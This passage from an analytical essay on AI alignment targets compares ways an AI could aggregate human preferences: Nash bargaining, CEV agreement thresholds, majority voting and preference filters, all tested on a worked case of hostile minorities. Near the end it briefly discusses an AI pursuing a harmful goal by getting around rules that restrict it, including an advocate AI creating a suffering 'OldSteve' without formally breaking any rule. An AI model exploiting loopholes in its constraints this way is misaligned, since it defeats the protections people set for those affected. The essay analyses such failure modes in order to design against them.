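With the worst outcome as fallback, the left side is 3/97, or 0.031, and the right side is 1.5/99.5 × 6/6, or 0.015, so Demand wins outright. With a random dictator as fallback, the right side is 0.93 and the condition fails by a wide margin. The condition does hold for two equal blocs, whose weights have a ratio of 1.

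The fallback could instead be each party's guaranteed minimum, meaning what that party could secure even if everyone else worked against it. In ordinary life, this would often be fairer than assuming the worst outcome. But if a powerful AI would carry out whatever a party's opponents wanted, that party could guarantee itself only its worst outcome, and the last row would apply again. The guaranteed minimum protects people only if they have something the AI can't take away. If a majority controlled the AI when talks failed, the 97 could guarantee themselves Shared benefit, but a hostile majority could likewise guarantee that Severe harm came about.

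Using a random dictator as the fallback also gives a small group of victims little protection from a hostile majority. If 97 people are hostile and 3 are their targets, the Nash solution with this fallback gives Severe harm a probability of about 97%. The targets have only 3% of the lottery to bargain with, and they can't offer the majority anything else it wants. If the fallback is Nothing, Severe harm has a probability of zero and Demand has a probability of 65%. Each target then gets a payoff of 0.03, just above what they would get if the AI did nothing.

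### Deep Democracy and the reader's example

The same issue came up in the discussion of *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures* (John, 2025). The post is for people who want the long-term future to go well by their own values but can't align a very capable AI to those values, or think it would be wrong to do so. It proposes an AI that responds to everyone's values and to how strongly they hold them. Asked how this would work, John favoured something like Nash bargaining.

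John gave a quick illustration in which everyone rates each outcome from 1 to 10 and the outcome with the highest product wins. This scale effectively puts the fallback just below each person's worst outcome. If people in the worked case rate their best outcome 10, their worst 1 and the others in proportion, each of the 97 rates Shared benefit 10 and Demand 9.87, while each of the 3 rates them 1 and 6.4. Demand wins, and would win even with 1 hostile person against 99 others. John said he was leaving out details, and later explained that the proper version measures gains from a default and considers only options that leave everyone at least as well off as the default would.

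A reader who had tried Nash bargaining in a model of a moral parliament replied that the result is very sensitive to that default. In the reader's example, people with one worldview care about everyone's suffering, while people with the other care only about what happens locally.

| Option | Gains over the status quo | Product | Gains over the worst outcome | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 and 10 | 20 | 10,002 and 12 | 120,024 |
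| B | 4 and 6 | 24 | 10,004 and 8 | 80,032 |

Option B wins if the fallback is the status quo, and option A wins if the fallback is the worst outcome. Relative to the status quo, the delegate who cares about everyone gains twice as much from B as from A. Relative to the worst outcome, which this delegate considers 10,000 worse than the status quo, the gain from B is only slightly larger than the gain from A. The delegate loses influence because caring about more people means having more to fear from the worst outcome, as the 97 do.

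The reader's team had first used a different default, which gave each worldview's delegate a share of the budget to spend freely. Hardly any bargains were possible, because most delegates already had an option that suited them well and didn't want to give it up for a compromise. This default could also be a fairly safe fallback for people, if nobody could use their share to hurt others. Without that restriction, the 3 could use theirs to punish the 97.

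### Bargaining without rewarding threats

Separate work aims to stop people from gaining by threatening harm. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, by the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor, starts from the CoCo value, a way of dividing gains when people can pay each other. Calculating this value involves considering every split of the players into two coalitions, each trying to maximise its own utility minus the other's.

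Suppose Bob has a button that would cost him $1 and Alice $100 if he pressed it. In a contest over who comes out further ahead, he would press it, because that puts him $99 ahead of her. The CoCo value gives him half of that lead, so Alice must pay him $49.50 to leave the button alone, and she would have to pay more if he invented a more destructive one.

Diffractor wants a rule under which adding such a button changes nobody's payoff. Diffractor found one for simple two-person games in which one person acts freely and the other can only pay, and argued that it is the only rule that satisfies a few natural conditions. Candidate rules also exist for larger groups, but Diffractor considers the work unfinished, partly because some of these rules are still vulnerable to threats that depend on what the other side does.

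This could help with people who only pretend to want others hurt, or who would hurt them only to gain an advantage. It helps less with the fanatics in PCEV, who sincerely want others hurt. Suppose Bob would enjoy pressing the button as much as receiving $10, so he will press it if there is no deal. Another of Diffractor's conditions is that nobody should get less than they could secure on their own, so Bob must get at least $10. A threat-resistant rule could still let Alice pay less than the $55 that the CoCo value would now require. But as long as Bob controls the button, she has to pay him something because he hates her.

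A random-dictator fallback gives every hostile person a chance of controlling the button. Using Nothing as the fallback removes that chance, which makes it the most promising choice for the worked case.

### The trouble with starting from nothing

Using "the AI does nothing" as the fallback favors people who need the AI's help less. Suppose the 97 have a disease that only the AI can cure, and the 3 don't. The AI would cure it under both Shared benefit and Demand, so the utilities of those options stay the same, but Nothing is now worth -10 to each of the 97. The Nash solution then raises the probability of Demand from 0.02 to 0.22. If Nothing were worth -49 to each of the 97, the 3 would get Demand for certain, without having to threaten anyone.

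Unlike Cederborg's fanatics, who gain because others fear what they might do, the 3 gain here simply because they lose little by waiting. The reader who replied to John said more generally that anyone who is happy with the default gets disproportionate bargaining power. The reader added that a default of "no future at all" would make it hard to reach any bargain with people who think humanity shouldn't continue.

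A designer could try to correct for this by choosing an imaginary fallback in which everyone is healthy and reasonably well off. The 97 would then bargain from a stronger position. But if the fallback is better than anything the AI can achieve for everyone at once, no deal will satisfy all the delegates, and the AI still needs some rule for what to do next.

The Nash solution considers only deals that leave nobody worse off than the fallback, so Demand can never become certain in the table's first row while even one person would lose from it. Even if the fallback is the ordinary status quo, this protection gives a veto to anyone who likes the world exactly as it is, much as Kaldor's test gives one to anyone who refuses all compensation. The AI might then have to do nothing. John accepted that defaults are a problem when many people face a large choice, and he assumed that making the problem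 manageable would require sacrificing someone or some desirable property of the rule.

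## Requiring unanimity, broad agreement or a majority

Instead of relying on bargaining, a designer could set how much agreement an action needs before the AI may take it. The strictest version requires that nobody lose, and the loosest requires only 51% agreement. CEV, as Yudkowsky described it in 2004, falls between the two.

### When nobody may lose

One proposed repair of PCEV keeps the random-dictator fallback but lets delegates vote only for Pareto improvements. This helps a lot in the original worked case if we measure improvements against Nothing. A dictator from the 97 would choose Shared benefit. A dictator from the 3 could get at most a lottery with a two-thirds chance of Demand, because any higher chance would leave the 97 worse off than under Nothing. Demand's overall probability is then 0.03 × 2/3 = 0.02, down from about 0.11 when the delegates could threaten Severe harm.

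Cederborg thinks the repair is incoherent. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, he argues that among billions of people, anything a powerful AI does will make things worse for someone. No action would then count as a Pareto improvement, so the delegates would have nothing to vote on. He says that inaction would also make things worse for someone. An idle AI can't be worse than a baseline of inaction, so his baseline must be a world in which nobody built the AI.

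A small change to the worked case shows what the claim requires. Suppose the 3 resent any help for the 97 and rate Shared benefit at -1 instead of 0. Then no single outcome improves on Nothing for everyone, since Shared benefit hurts the 3 and the other two outcomes hurt the 97. The same would be true if only one of the 3 resented the help.

A lottery between Shared benefit and Demand can still please everyone. If x is the probability of Demand, the lottery is worth

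(1 − x) × 1 + x × (−0.5) = 1 − 1.5x to each of the 97, and

(1 − x) × (−1) + x × 6 = 7x − 1 to each of the 3.

Both are above zero when x is between 1/7 and 2/3, so every lottery in that range is a Pareto improvement on Nothing. Under the repaired PCEV, a dictator from the 97 would now have to give Demand a probability of 1/7, and one from the 3 would still choose 2/3. Resentment therefore raises Demand's overall probability from 2% to about 16%, although the 3 want Demand no more than before and have threatened nobody.

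The range narrows as the resentment grows. If the 3 rated Shared benefit at -12, they would need at least a two-thirds chance of Demand, which is also the most the 97 would accept. Below -12, no lottery would be acceptable to both groups. In general, when two sides have different favourite outcomes, we can divide what each side would lose from the other's favourite by what it would gain from its own. If the two ratios multiply to 1 or more, no lottery between those outcomes helps both sides. For example, one person might want an AI to preserve a statue and another might want the AI to melt it down. If each would hate the wrong result more than they would enjoy the right one, no weighted coin toss could satisfy them both.

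So Cederborg's claim requires conflicts in which no available chance of gain makes up for the risk of loss and payment doesn't help either, as with the objector who would refuse any amount. The objections don't have to be infinitely strong. Such conflicts probably exist among 8 billion people, unless extrapolation removes them all.

The claim needs even less if the designer bans lotteries. One reason to ban them is that everyone in the worked case may welcome the lottery beforehand, but once the AI has drawn a result, either the 3 or the 97 are worse off than if it had done nothing. If unanimity is supposed to protect people from actually ending up worse off, the lottery doesn't provide that protection.

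There is also a case against letting each person's wishes decide what happens to them. When Yudkowsky discussed giving each person a separate wish, he asked, "are you sure you don't want a tyranny of the 95% majority?" He gave the example of a six-month-old, whose mind may contain no wish to become an adult. An AI that extrapolated only that mind might produce a much more capable infant who never grew up. Most adults would want to intervene. Yudkowsky was not certain they would be right, and he saw that uncertainty as one more reason not to make individual wishes final.

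### Why CEV makes it easier to say no

Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal requires broad agreement, but less to prevent something than to bring something about. He pictures the possible futures as a space that the AI can steer through. The AI needs little agreement to rule out a narrow slice of that space, but a lot to steer everyone into one. For example, preventing one form of cruelty leaves nearly every other future open, while making everybody live under one religion's law leaves very few.

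Agreement here grows as more people actively agree and as they hold their wishes with stronger emotions or a more settled philosophy. It shrinks as more people actively disagree, though muddled opposition counts for less. Yudkowsky gives no formula for when a determined 10% of humanity could counter a lukewarm 60%, but if influence were numbers times strength, each of the 10% would have to care more than six times as much as each of the 60%. If the 60% were so muddled that their wishes counted for half, caring more than three times as much would be enough.

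Yudkowsky also trusts a distant extrapolation more as a reason to prevent something than as a reason to do something. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our far-future selves would place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive could understand. He thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

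A simple rule, invented here for illustration, shows the effect of counting yes and no unequally. The AI may take an action only if the total strength of support is more than c times the total strength of opposition, both measured against Nothing. When c is 1, yes and no count equally. The table varies the number of hostile people and assumes that the utilities in the worked case are comparable and that each hostile person rates Shared benefit at -1.

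| Weight on opposition (c) | Fewest hostile people who can get Demand approved | Fewest hostile people who can block Shared benefit | Fewest targets who can block Severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50 | 10 |
| 3 | 21 | 25 | 4 |
| 10 | 46 | 10 | 1 |

Giving more weight to opposition makes it harder for a small group to impose Demand and lets even a single target stop Severe harm. It also lets a smaller group deprive everyone else of a benefit. At a weight of 10, the 3 hostile people in the worked case still can't block Shared benefit, but 10 such people could.

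The hope expressed on Arbital that a few vegans could protect animals depends on how much everyone else gains from hurting the animals. Suppose 98 people each value cheap meat from cruel farms at 0.1, because good substitutes are available, and 2 vegans each rate the farms at -10. Total support is 9.8 and total opposition is 20, so the farms fail if opposition is given a weight of 1 or more. If the 98 people valued the meat at 0.5 each, their support would be 49, and the farms would pass at a weight of 1 but fail at a weight of 3.

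The rule treats 2 people who consider dancing a sin the same way as those vegans. If the 2 rated other people's dancing at -10, and each of the 98 valued dancing at 0.5, the AI would stop the dancing at a weight of 3. Yudkowsky's preference for settled philosophies doesn't help, since a fanatic may have a very settled one. Measuring the narrowness of a slice of the future also requires some way to count futures, the same difficulty that gave Bob his power under variance normalisation.

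Yudkowsky hoped that humanity's extrapolated volition would choose a small set of background rules for the world, comparable to laws of nature, and would not try to perfect the details of individual lives. Such rules might remove ageing without interfering with the dancers. But he did not want programmers to build this restriction in at the start.

### Would such an AI do anything?

One objection to requiring broad agreement is that the AI could be expensive and still change very little, because moral disagreement might survive extrapolation on nearly every important question.

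Arbital accepts that the AI should stay out of questions like pizza toppings, but answers that if people's wishes don't cohere on any question, the designers have probably chosen a silly way of working out what people want. Arbital compares this to fetching juice for two people when you can carry only one kind. You bring one they both like if you can. Otherwise, you look for a kind that one of them likes and the other doesn't mind, and flip a coin or something similar to decide who wins. It would be strange to bring nothing because their tastes conflict. A large group is harder to please, but you could at least give the starving ones pizza with a topping they already like.

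This is a good reply to the claim that an AI could find nothing worth doing. Hardly anybody objects to feeding the hungry, and the few who do would have to object very strongly to outweigh the gain. The reply is less convincing for disputes that remain after everyone has been fed, such as how to divide the stars or which new minds to create. These disputes have no option that everyone can tolerate, and if the AI leaves them alone, whoever gets there first may decide them.

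Redefining extrapolation whenever the answers fail to cohere is also risky. If designers keep trying definitions until one produces agreement, they may end up with the definition whose flaws are hardest to see. Arbital warns against taking a dozen tries for this reason. In 2004, Yudkowsky thought programmers should get about three tries.

He had also begun to doubt the rule before finishing the essay. Its high bar for action would apply to changing the rule too, so humanity might be stuck with the programmers' first attempt even if nearly everyone could see a better one. He wrote that "compromise is itself a meta-rule", and people who must compromise on how to get rid of compromise may never manage it. He therefore moved the rule from the required starting design to a list of features that humanity might choose later. Those features could appear in the starting design only if they did not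 make it too hard to change.

Elsewhere in the essay, he thought it might be enough for writing the AI's successor if the AI were 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on a proposition. Accepting that level of agreement makes deadlock much less likely, but it also means that the 80% bloc in his warning, which votes to disenfranchise the other 20%, would be about large enough to get its way.

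### What a majority can do

A simple majority vote has some advantages over the rules discussed so far. Because it ignores how strongly people feel, it doesn't need a common scale for measuring the strength of their preferences, and nobody gains influence by hating more intensely.

With more than two options, a designer must say what counts as the majority's choice. Garrabrant (2022), in *Voting Theory Introduction*, gives the usual test, the Condorcet criterion, under which an option that would beat every other option in a one-on-one vote should win. Shared benefit meets this condition in the worked case. It beats Demand and Severe harm by 97 votes to 3, and Nothing by 97 to 0, or by 97 to 3 if the hostile people resent it.

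Sometimes no option beats every other by majority vote, as with the three groups whose majority preferences run in a circle. Rules then differ in which option they choose, and Arrow's theorem shows that no rule based on people's rankings can meet all of his fairness conditions.

Methods that meet the Condorcet criterion and always name a single winner also have a flaw called the no-show paradox. A person's favourite may win if they stay at home but lose if they vote for it. An AI that used such a method could serve some people better by leaving out their preferences.

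Garrabrant has also proposed a weaker alternative to the Condorcet criterion. Under this lottery Condorcet criterion, an option is sure to win only if it would defeat every lottery over the options as well as every other option. Suppose three villages must agree on where to build a clinic. Each rates its own site at 1, the other villages' sites at 0 and a remote crossroads at 0.2. The crossroads beats each village's site by two votes to one, so the ordinary criterion selects it. But if the villages drew lots among their own sites, each would have an expected rating of 1/3, and all three would prefer that to the crossroads. A rule can therefore meet the lottery criterion without choosing the crossroads.

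Neither criterion protects a minority from a united majority. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* describes a bloc of 51% who agree about everything and think it would be "sort of nice" if the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible. The bloc's favourite outcome wins a majority vote against every alternative and every lottery, because the same 51% vote for it each time. Any AI that follows either criterion must therefore bring about that outcome.

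A majority bloc can impose a harm that its members barely want. If the harm is worth 0.01 to each of 51 people and -100 to each of the other 49, the gains add up to 0.51 and the losses to 4,900. The plain sum would reject this, and so would a compensation test if resources were worth the same to everyone. In the worked case too, majority voting gives the weakest protection where the stakes are highest. Once 51 of the 100 people are hostile, they can vote Severe harm through, whereas the plain sum would not select it until 97 were hostile.

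Cederborg points out that voters in an ordinary democracy rarely get to decide whether to turn on a minority. They elect people to offices with limited powers, and a government that turned on 49% of the population might start a civil war. A majority that barely cared would not take that risk. A sufficiently powerful AI could remove the risk, and then even a weak preference would be enough for the majority to act. Extrapolation might also make united majorities more common, especially if many people value sharing the majority's values for its own sake.

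Using chance to choose the outcome doesn't necessarily help the 49%. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) propose a voting rule for training language models, partly because the standard way of training them on human feedback can fail to respect what most people prefer. Their rule, maximal lotteries, picks a lottery that no other lottery would defeat in a majority comparison. With three equal groups whose preferences run in a circle, it gives each option a one-third chance. According to *(Geometrically) Maximal Lottery-Lotteries Exist*, no rule without chance can meet the Condorcet criterion, ignore duplicate candidates and also keep a result that two separate electorates each reached when the two are combined. Maximal lotteries avoid this conflict. But as *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) explains, whenever one option defeats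 all the others, the maximal lottery gives it a probability of 1, so a bloc of 51% would be certain to get its way. This may be tolerable when a chatbot chooses between two answers, since the losers get an answer they like less, but it would be a terrible rule for deciding what a powerful AI may do to people.

Making the majority uncertain of victory does help. Suppose the delegates believe that one person, drawn by lot, will decide, and that anyone from the 49 would use all available resources for their own side, causing a loss of 1 to each of the 51. The lottery is then worth 0.51 × 0.01 − 0.49 × 1, or about −0.48, to each of the 51, so they would gladly agree to leave the 49 alone. But this lottery is the random-dictator fallback again, and it protects 49 people from a careless majority through the same uncertainty that gives 3 fanatics leverage over 97. Cederborg observes that removing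 the lottery to stop the fanatics restores the majority's unlimited power.

A designer could instead require more votes for an action, such as 80 out of 100. The bloc of 51 could then no longer have the others harmed. But any 21 people could block Shared benefit, even if they minded it only slightly, and 80 hostile people could still have the remaining 20 harmed.

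## Limiting which preferences count

Voting rules count a wish to hurt someone like any other wish, however high the threshold. A designer could try to keep such wishes from having any effect. Extrapolation might remove them, or the AI could discard them before it combines people's preferences. The AI could also give each person a say in which of other people's preferences about them count.

### Would extrapolation get rid of hatred?

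Fred's wish to kill Steve disappeared because he already believed that hatred was no reason to kill and hoped to stop hating. Yudkowsky adds that this hope would have grown stronger over the years, even after Fred stopped believing the myth behind it. But a Fred who was content with his hatred could go through the same process and still want Steve dead.

Extrapolation could even make some people's preferences more dangerous. A man who thinks that God wants heretics punished may feel no hatred and wish he were more devoted to his duty. If the AI models him as the person he wishes he were, that version of him will want the punishment more. Better knowledge might change his mind, but only if his sense of duty depends on a false belief about God.

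Yudkowsky thought that most people probably yearn to be better, but called his own grounds for this "worthless reasoning". If too few people yearned for this, he would have let the programmers try again, for example by extrapolating an imaginary civilisation of exceptionally nice people, which would mean choosing people for their values.

Cederborg and a reader of his 2025 post argued about a believer who thinks any powerful AI is unethical if it leaves heretics unpunished, and must not decide the fate of the world. The reader suggested that heresy might mean nothing to people who knew the truth about the universe, but gave only a 20% chance that such convictions would disappear. Cederborg replied that the conviction is too simple for reflection to undo. Many people feel that certain acts make someone wicked, whatever good that person does afterwards, and they don't reach this view through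 a chain of reasoning that might contain an error.

Simple convictions sometimes fade. Yudkowsky remarks that even most American abolitionists in 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage. But acceptance of it took generations and still isn't universal, and a designer has to worry about the few people who never change their minds.

The share of hostile people whose minds extrapolation must change depends on the rule for combining preferences. Suppose 5% of people are initially hostile, and the delegates bargain with a random dictator as the fallback. With Yudkowsky's numbers, where Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good, extrapolation must change the minds of about 80% of the hostile people before the fallback is better than nothing for everyone else. If Hell is 10,000 times as bad, it must change the minds of 99.8% of them. If everyone has a veto, one remaining hostile person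 can block the AI.

A designer who adjusts the extrapolation until the fanatics' extrapolated preferences are harmless is also filtering preferences, but the filter is hidden inside a model of people's minds. It would be better to use a filter that people can inspect.

### Filters on malice and on preferences about others

In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi starts with something close to extrapolation. In his example, Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B, but only medicine A would help him. Harsanyi says Ron's informed preference is for A. He also disregards "spurious" preferences, such as a compulsion to wash one's hands all day or a fashionable taste that someone has talked himself into. On this view, Fred's professed wish to protect people from Steve is spurious, because Fred is deceiving himself. But his hatred is genuine, and he may have all his facts about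 Steve right.

In a 1977 essay, Harsanyi therefore also excluded all preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He argued that morality rests on goodwill towards other people, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help that person hurt someone else out of spite.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew a broader distinction in the same year, between personal preferences, about what someone gets for themselves, and external preferences, about what other people get. Suppose a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and many people who never swim vote for the pool because they admire athletes. Each swimmer then benefits from an admirer's preference as well as their own. Dworkin considered this a kind of double counting that breaks the promise to count everyone equally. Racist preferences also break it, by making their targets count for less.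 Ng likewise argues that social evaluation should ignore concern for other people's welfare, whether altruistic or malicious.

In his essay *Laundering Preferences*, Robert Goodin defended screening the preferences that go into a collective decision, as well as using rights to limit the outcomes. He argued that this screening can respect people's own choices, since people often have wants they would rather not have and choose to keep some of them out of public debate. That resembles Yudkowsky's condition that the AI should consider only the desires a person wants it to consider, but it doesn't help with people who are proud of their hostility.

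The filters give different results for the 3 hostile people in the worked case, depending on those people's motives. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* defines such preferences as a willingness to make others worse off even at a cost to oneself, and distinguishes spite, envy and malice from punishing someone who has broken a social norm. A filter based on that distinction would exclude the 3 people's demand if they were spiteful, but might allow it if they sincerely thought the 97 had broken a sacred law. Dworkin's filter would exclude the demand in both cases, but it would also exclude a mother's wish for her son to recover from an illness.

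Ng's version has a different gap. It removes concern for others but still counts any pleasure the hostile people get from watching a punishment, because that pleasure is part of their own welfare. With 97 hostile people and 3 targets, Severe harm would again have a higher plain sum than Shared benefit if each hostile person's pleasure from watching it exceeded about 3.1.

In *Utilitarianism and beyond*, Sen and Williams (1982) mention the milder option of valuing personal preferences more highly than external ones. Under range normalisation, the 3 got Demand because they gained 1.80 in total while the 97 lost 1.44. Cutting the weight of hostile preferences by just over 20% would reverse this result. But a fixed discount fails if people fear a bad enough outcome. If each of the 97 rated Severe harm at -10,000 instead of -100, the designer would have to cut the weight by more than 99%.

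### Does the designer then choose the values?

Yudkowsky considered programming an AI to extrapolate compassion but not hatred, but objected that somebody must first decide that compassion is good and hatred is bad. That judgement comes from a human mind, so he preferred to extrapolate people's ability to make it. Heath (1988), in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, makes a similar complaint about how Harsanyi sets aside choices caused by rashness or strong excitement. Heath calls the resulting theory internally inconsistent and potentially hostile to individual freedom.

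The worry is reasonable, because a long enough list of unacceptable motives could exclude almost anyone. Sen and Williams describe how the economist Peter Hammond revises people's utilities to account for rights and other considerations, and how he admits that the result "may bear little relation to individual preferences". An AI that used utilities revised in this way could claim to serve people while taking little account of what they prefer.

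But counting hateful preferences is also the designer's decision, and it affects the people who are hated. A designer who wants to avoid judging motives can look for a filter that lets the person a preference concerns decide whether it counts.

### Cederborg's rule in the worked case

Cederborg proposes a rule of this kind in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*. The AI takes a preference about a person, Steve, into account only if it counts as concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve would approve of the AI taking it into account. The same applies to preferences about anyone else whose preferences the AI extrapolates.

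In the worked case, the 3 want Demand and Severe harm only because they want the 97 punished. The AI ignores these preferences because they show no concern for the 97, who would not approve of them. Each of the 3 then counts as indifferent among all four outcomes. The plain sum gives Shared benefit 97, Demand -48.5 and Severe harm -9,700. Under a compensation test, the 3 now count as offering no compensation, however little they care about resources.

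The rule also protects small groups of victims. With 97 hostile people and 3 targets, Shared benefit gets 3 and Severe harm gets -300. Even if 99 people wanted to punish one person, the rule would prevent it.

The rule can still give a bad result when a designer combines it with range normalisation. Suppose Demand would also move a noisy road away from the homes of the 3, which is worth 0.01 to each of them. After the AI removes their hostile preferences, the road is the only thing they care about, and range normalisation scales its value up to 1 unit for each of them. The 3 would gain 3 units in total from Demand and the 97 would lose 1.44, so the AI would punish the 97 to make the street slightly quieter for the 3. The designer can prevent this by fixing each person's scale before removing any preferences.

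Bargaining needs a similar fix. The Nash bargaining solution multiplies everyone's gains, and indifferent people gain nothing from any deal, so including them would make every product zero. The AI would have to leave them out of the formula. It would also need a safe way to break ties, because the lottery could make an indifferent person dictator, and that person's delegate might then pick Severe harm at random.

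### Which preferences are about a person?

Applying Cederborg's rule requires judging whom a preference is about and whether it shows concern for them. The table compares the rule with the two other filters.

| Preference | Filter on malice | Filter on all preferences about others | Cederborg's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| To see the 97 suffer, out of spite | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| To punish the 97 because they deserve it | May count | Excluded | Excluded |
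| For one's child to be healthy | Counts | Excluded | Counts |
| To convert Steve by force and so save his soul | Counts | Excluded | Counts if it is concern for his well-being |
| For the AI to be ethical, which requires it to punish heretics | May count | Unclear | Unclear |
| To flood a valley where three people live, for its water | Counts | Counts | Counts |

The forced conversion is a problem because persecutors have often believed they were helping their victims. A designer could say that Steve's own informed preferences determine what is good for him, as Harsanyi does with Ron's medicine. The missionary's wish would then count only if a well-informed Steve agreed with it. But this wouldn't work for Yudkowsky's six-month-old, who may have no wish to grow up, so adults' concern has to count there without the child's agreement.

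The believer's preference for an ethical AI doesn't explicitly mention Steve, but the AI can satisfy it only by punishing Steve. A rule that covers only preferences that mention a person would therefore miss it. Broadening the rule to every preference whose satisfaction affects Steve would make it cover nearly everything, and Steve could veto a new railway because of the noise.

A middle course would be to ask whether someone would still want an outcome if it had the same effects on everything except Steve. The water company would still want its reservoir if nobody lived in the valley, but the believer wouldn't care how the AI treated an empty room. This test seems to get the clearest cases right, but it requires the AI to work out why people want things, which is harder than recording what they want.

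The test also distinguishes people who consider dancing a sin from vegans, whom a rule based on strength of opposition would treat alike. People who consider dancing a sin object to what the dancers do, so the AI would ignore their objection unless the dancers approved or it was really concern for the dancers. Vegans object to what happens to the animals, and would still object if machines ran the farms. Their preference could count, although meat-eaters might insist that it is about what meat-eaters do. The animals' own preferences would not count unless the AI extrapolated them too. Yampolskiy (2019) notes suggestions that CEV should include the interests of animals, future people and potential people.

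Cederborg's rule also leaves shared surroundings to ordinary aggregation. It gives no answer in the dispute over the statue, because neither side's preference is about a person. It also doesn't protect people from harm that nobody intends. If each of 97 people gains 10 from a reservoir and each of the 3 people in the valley loses 100, the gains add up to 970 and the losses to 300, so the plain sum favors flooding the valley. Cederborg accepts that influence over preferences about oneself is necessary for safety but not sufficient.

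### Private choices that both people would change

Giving people control over their own affairs can also conflict with what everybody wants. Sen and Williams give the example of Mr A, who doesn't want to read a certain book but wants even more strongly for Ms B not to read it. Ms B would like to read it, but would like it even more if Mr A had to. Only one of them can read the book.

| Outcome | Worth to A | Worth to B | Worth to A without preferences about B | Worth to B without preferences about A |
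|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A reads it | -2 | 6 | -2 | 0 |
| B reads it | -5 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

If A may decide about his own reading, "nobody reads it" beats "A reads it". If B may decide about hers, "B reads it" beats "nobody reads it". But both people prefer "A reads it" to "B reads it", so the group's preferences form a circle. Sen proved in 1970 that no rule can handle every combination of preferences, follow unanimous preferences, let at least two people each decide one private matter, and always avoid such circles.

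The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed in 1974 that broader private rights can conflict with each other even if the rule doesn't have to follow unanimous preferences. Suppose A wants to wear the same colour as B, B wants to wear a different colour from A, and each has the right to choose their own colour. Whatever they are wearing, one of them would rather change.

Cederborg's rule avoids these circles because it doesn't guarantee anyone a particular outcome. He makes this point in a comment on *The ELYSIUM Proposal* (Roko, 2024), a plan to give each person a separate world. Under his rule, people control which preferences about them the AI adopts, and the AI then combines the preferences that remain. In the example, the AI would use the last two columns of the table and let B read the book, because that outcome totals 3, compared with 0 if nobody reads it and -2 if A does.

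The remaining drawback is that A and B would both have preferred A to read the book. The approval part of the rule may remove even this drawback. If A approves of the AI counting B's wish that A read the book, the total for "A reads it" rises to 4 and that option wins. A has a reason to approve, since he would rather read the book than let B read it. But if people can give approval for the sake of its consequences, others can try to manipulate them into giving it. B might cultivate a taste for books that A hates so that A agrees to read them himself.

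A designer could also disregard the unanimous preference. According to Sen and Williams, the economist James Mirrlees suggests ignoring some effects of this kind when A "could just decide not to be unhappy" about B's reading. Little is lost in this example if A and B are willing to forgo the deal. Ignoring people's wishes would be harder to defend in a case with higher stakes, such as two families who both want to exchange obligations.

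### Can an AI that serves a group leave Dave alone?

In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg makes the much broader claim that no AI we could describe as doing what a group wants can give each person meaningful influence over which preferences about that person it adopts. This would rule out every version of CEV that takes its goal from humanity as a whole.

His argument uses a man called Dave, who likes to crack his knuckles and wants to keep liking it. Everybody else wants him to change. They all agree that everyone feels equally strongly and that the group's will is to stop the habit. Nobody has views about autonomy or about whether to follow the group's will, and the AI can alter Dave without side effects. An AI that does what the group wants will alter Dave, while one that gives him influence over preferences about himself will leave him alone, so no AI can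 belong to both categories.

The argument is valid for this case, but much of its force comes from how Cederborg describes the group. "Everyone decides about their own knuckles, and the majority decides the rest" is also an aggregation rule. A designer who uses it could reasonably say that the AI acts for the group, much as people say that a democracy with a bill of rights acts for its citizens. Cederborg would refuse to call this AI a group AI, but that would be a disagreement about what the term means.

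The claim is stronger as a warning about CEV in its usual form. An actual population includes many people who care about autonomy, so humanity's extrapolated volition might well choose to leave Dave alone. Yudkowsky hoped for something like this when he guessed that the successor to the first version of CEV would contain a bill of rights. But Dave would then depend on other people's goodwill, because his own volition would be one among billions. Under Cederborg's rule, he would have some protection even if nobody else cared about his autonomy.

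Cederborg also compares people in a group to cells in a body. If Gregg wants to upload his mind to a computer and leave no living cells behind, an AI that does what he wants will kill all his cells, and nobody would think it had misunderstood him. Likewise, he argues, an AI could serve a group perfectly and be terrible for its members. The comparison helps rebut the idea that some independent group mind would object to an obvious atrocity. But it is incomplete, because Gregg's cells have no wishes for the AI to combine, whereas a group's decision comes from its members' wishes and can be made to depend on each member's consent.

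The argument about Dave also doesn't show that every AI without this protection is dangerous. The evidence of danger comes from cases such as the fanatics in PCEV and the majority of 51%, where a particular rule gives hostile people power. A rule that required everyone's consent could protect Steve too, although it might never let the AI act. Cederborg would answer that once a clever AI has the goal of hurting Steve, it will find a way around any rules that restrict its actions, so it is safest to protect him before the AI adopts that goal. This is a good reason to use Cederborg's rule, even if it may not be the only possible protection.

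### A separate world for each person

Roko would reduce conflict by giving people control over separate places. Each person would have an AI advocate that builds their utopia. Baseline rules would forbid unwanted torture and prevent people from using their utopias as weapons. Roko argues that most human conflicts arise from proximity, and that people in very isolated places need little policing.

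In the worked case, the 3 could then live as they liked without the 97. But they could still want the 97 punished, and their advocates would be clever AIs looking for a way to do it. Cederborg describes one way in his comments. An advocate creates OldSteve, someone Steve might have become, whose moral views make him consent enthusiastically to being created. OldSteve then suffers terribly from causes within his own mind. Nobody tortures him, so the advocate breaks no rule, but Steve regards him as a version of himself and would find his suffering horrific.

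Roko replied that an advocate should not know that Steve exists, and proposed a "cosmic block" to hide people from one another's worlds. Someone who can't remember Steve has no reason to create OldSteve. Roko conceded that a person might still create someone similar, and that preferences for harming people in general are harder to deal with, since the 3 could give up on the 97 and fill their own world with new people to mistreat. Roko considered informed consent the neatest limit, perhaps with a check on how much of a created person's life is miserable.

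Cederborg's rule would not fully solve this problem either, because it covers only the people whose preferences the AI extrapolates at the start. A designer could extend it to created minds, but their approval is a weak safeguard because, as OldSteve shows, a mind can be designed to approve.

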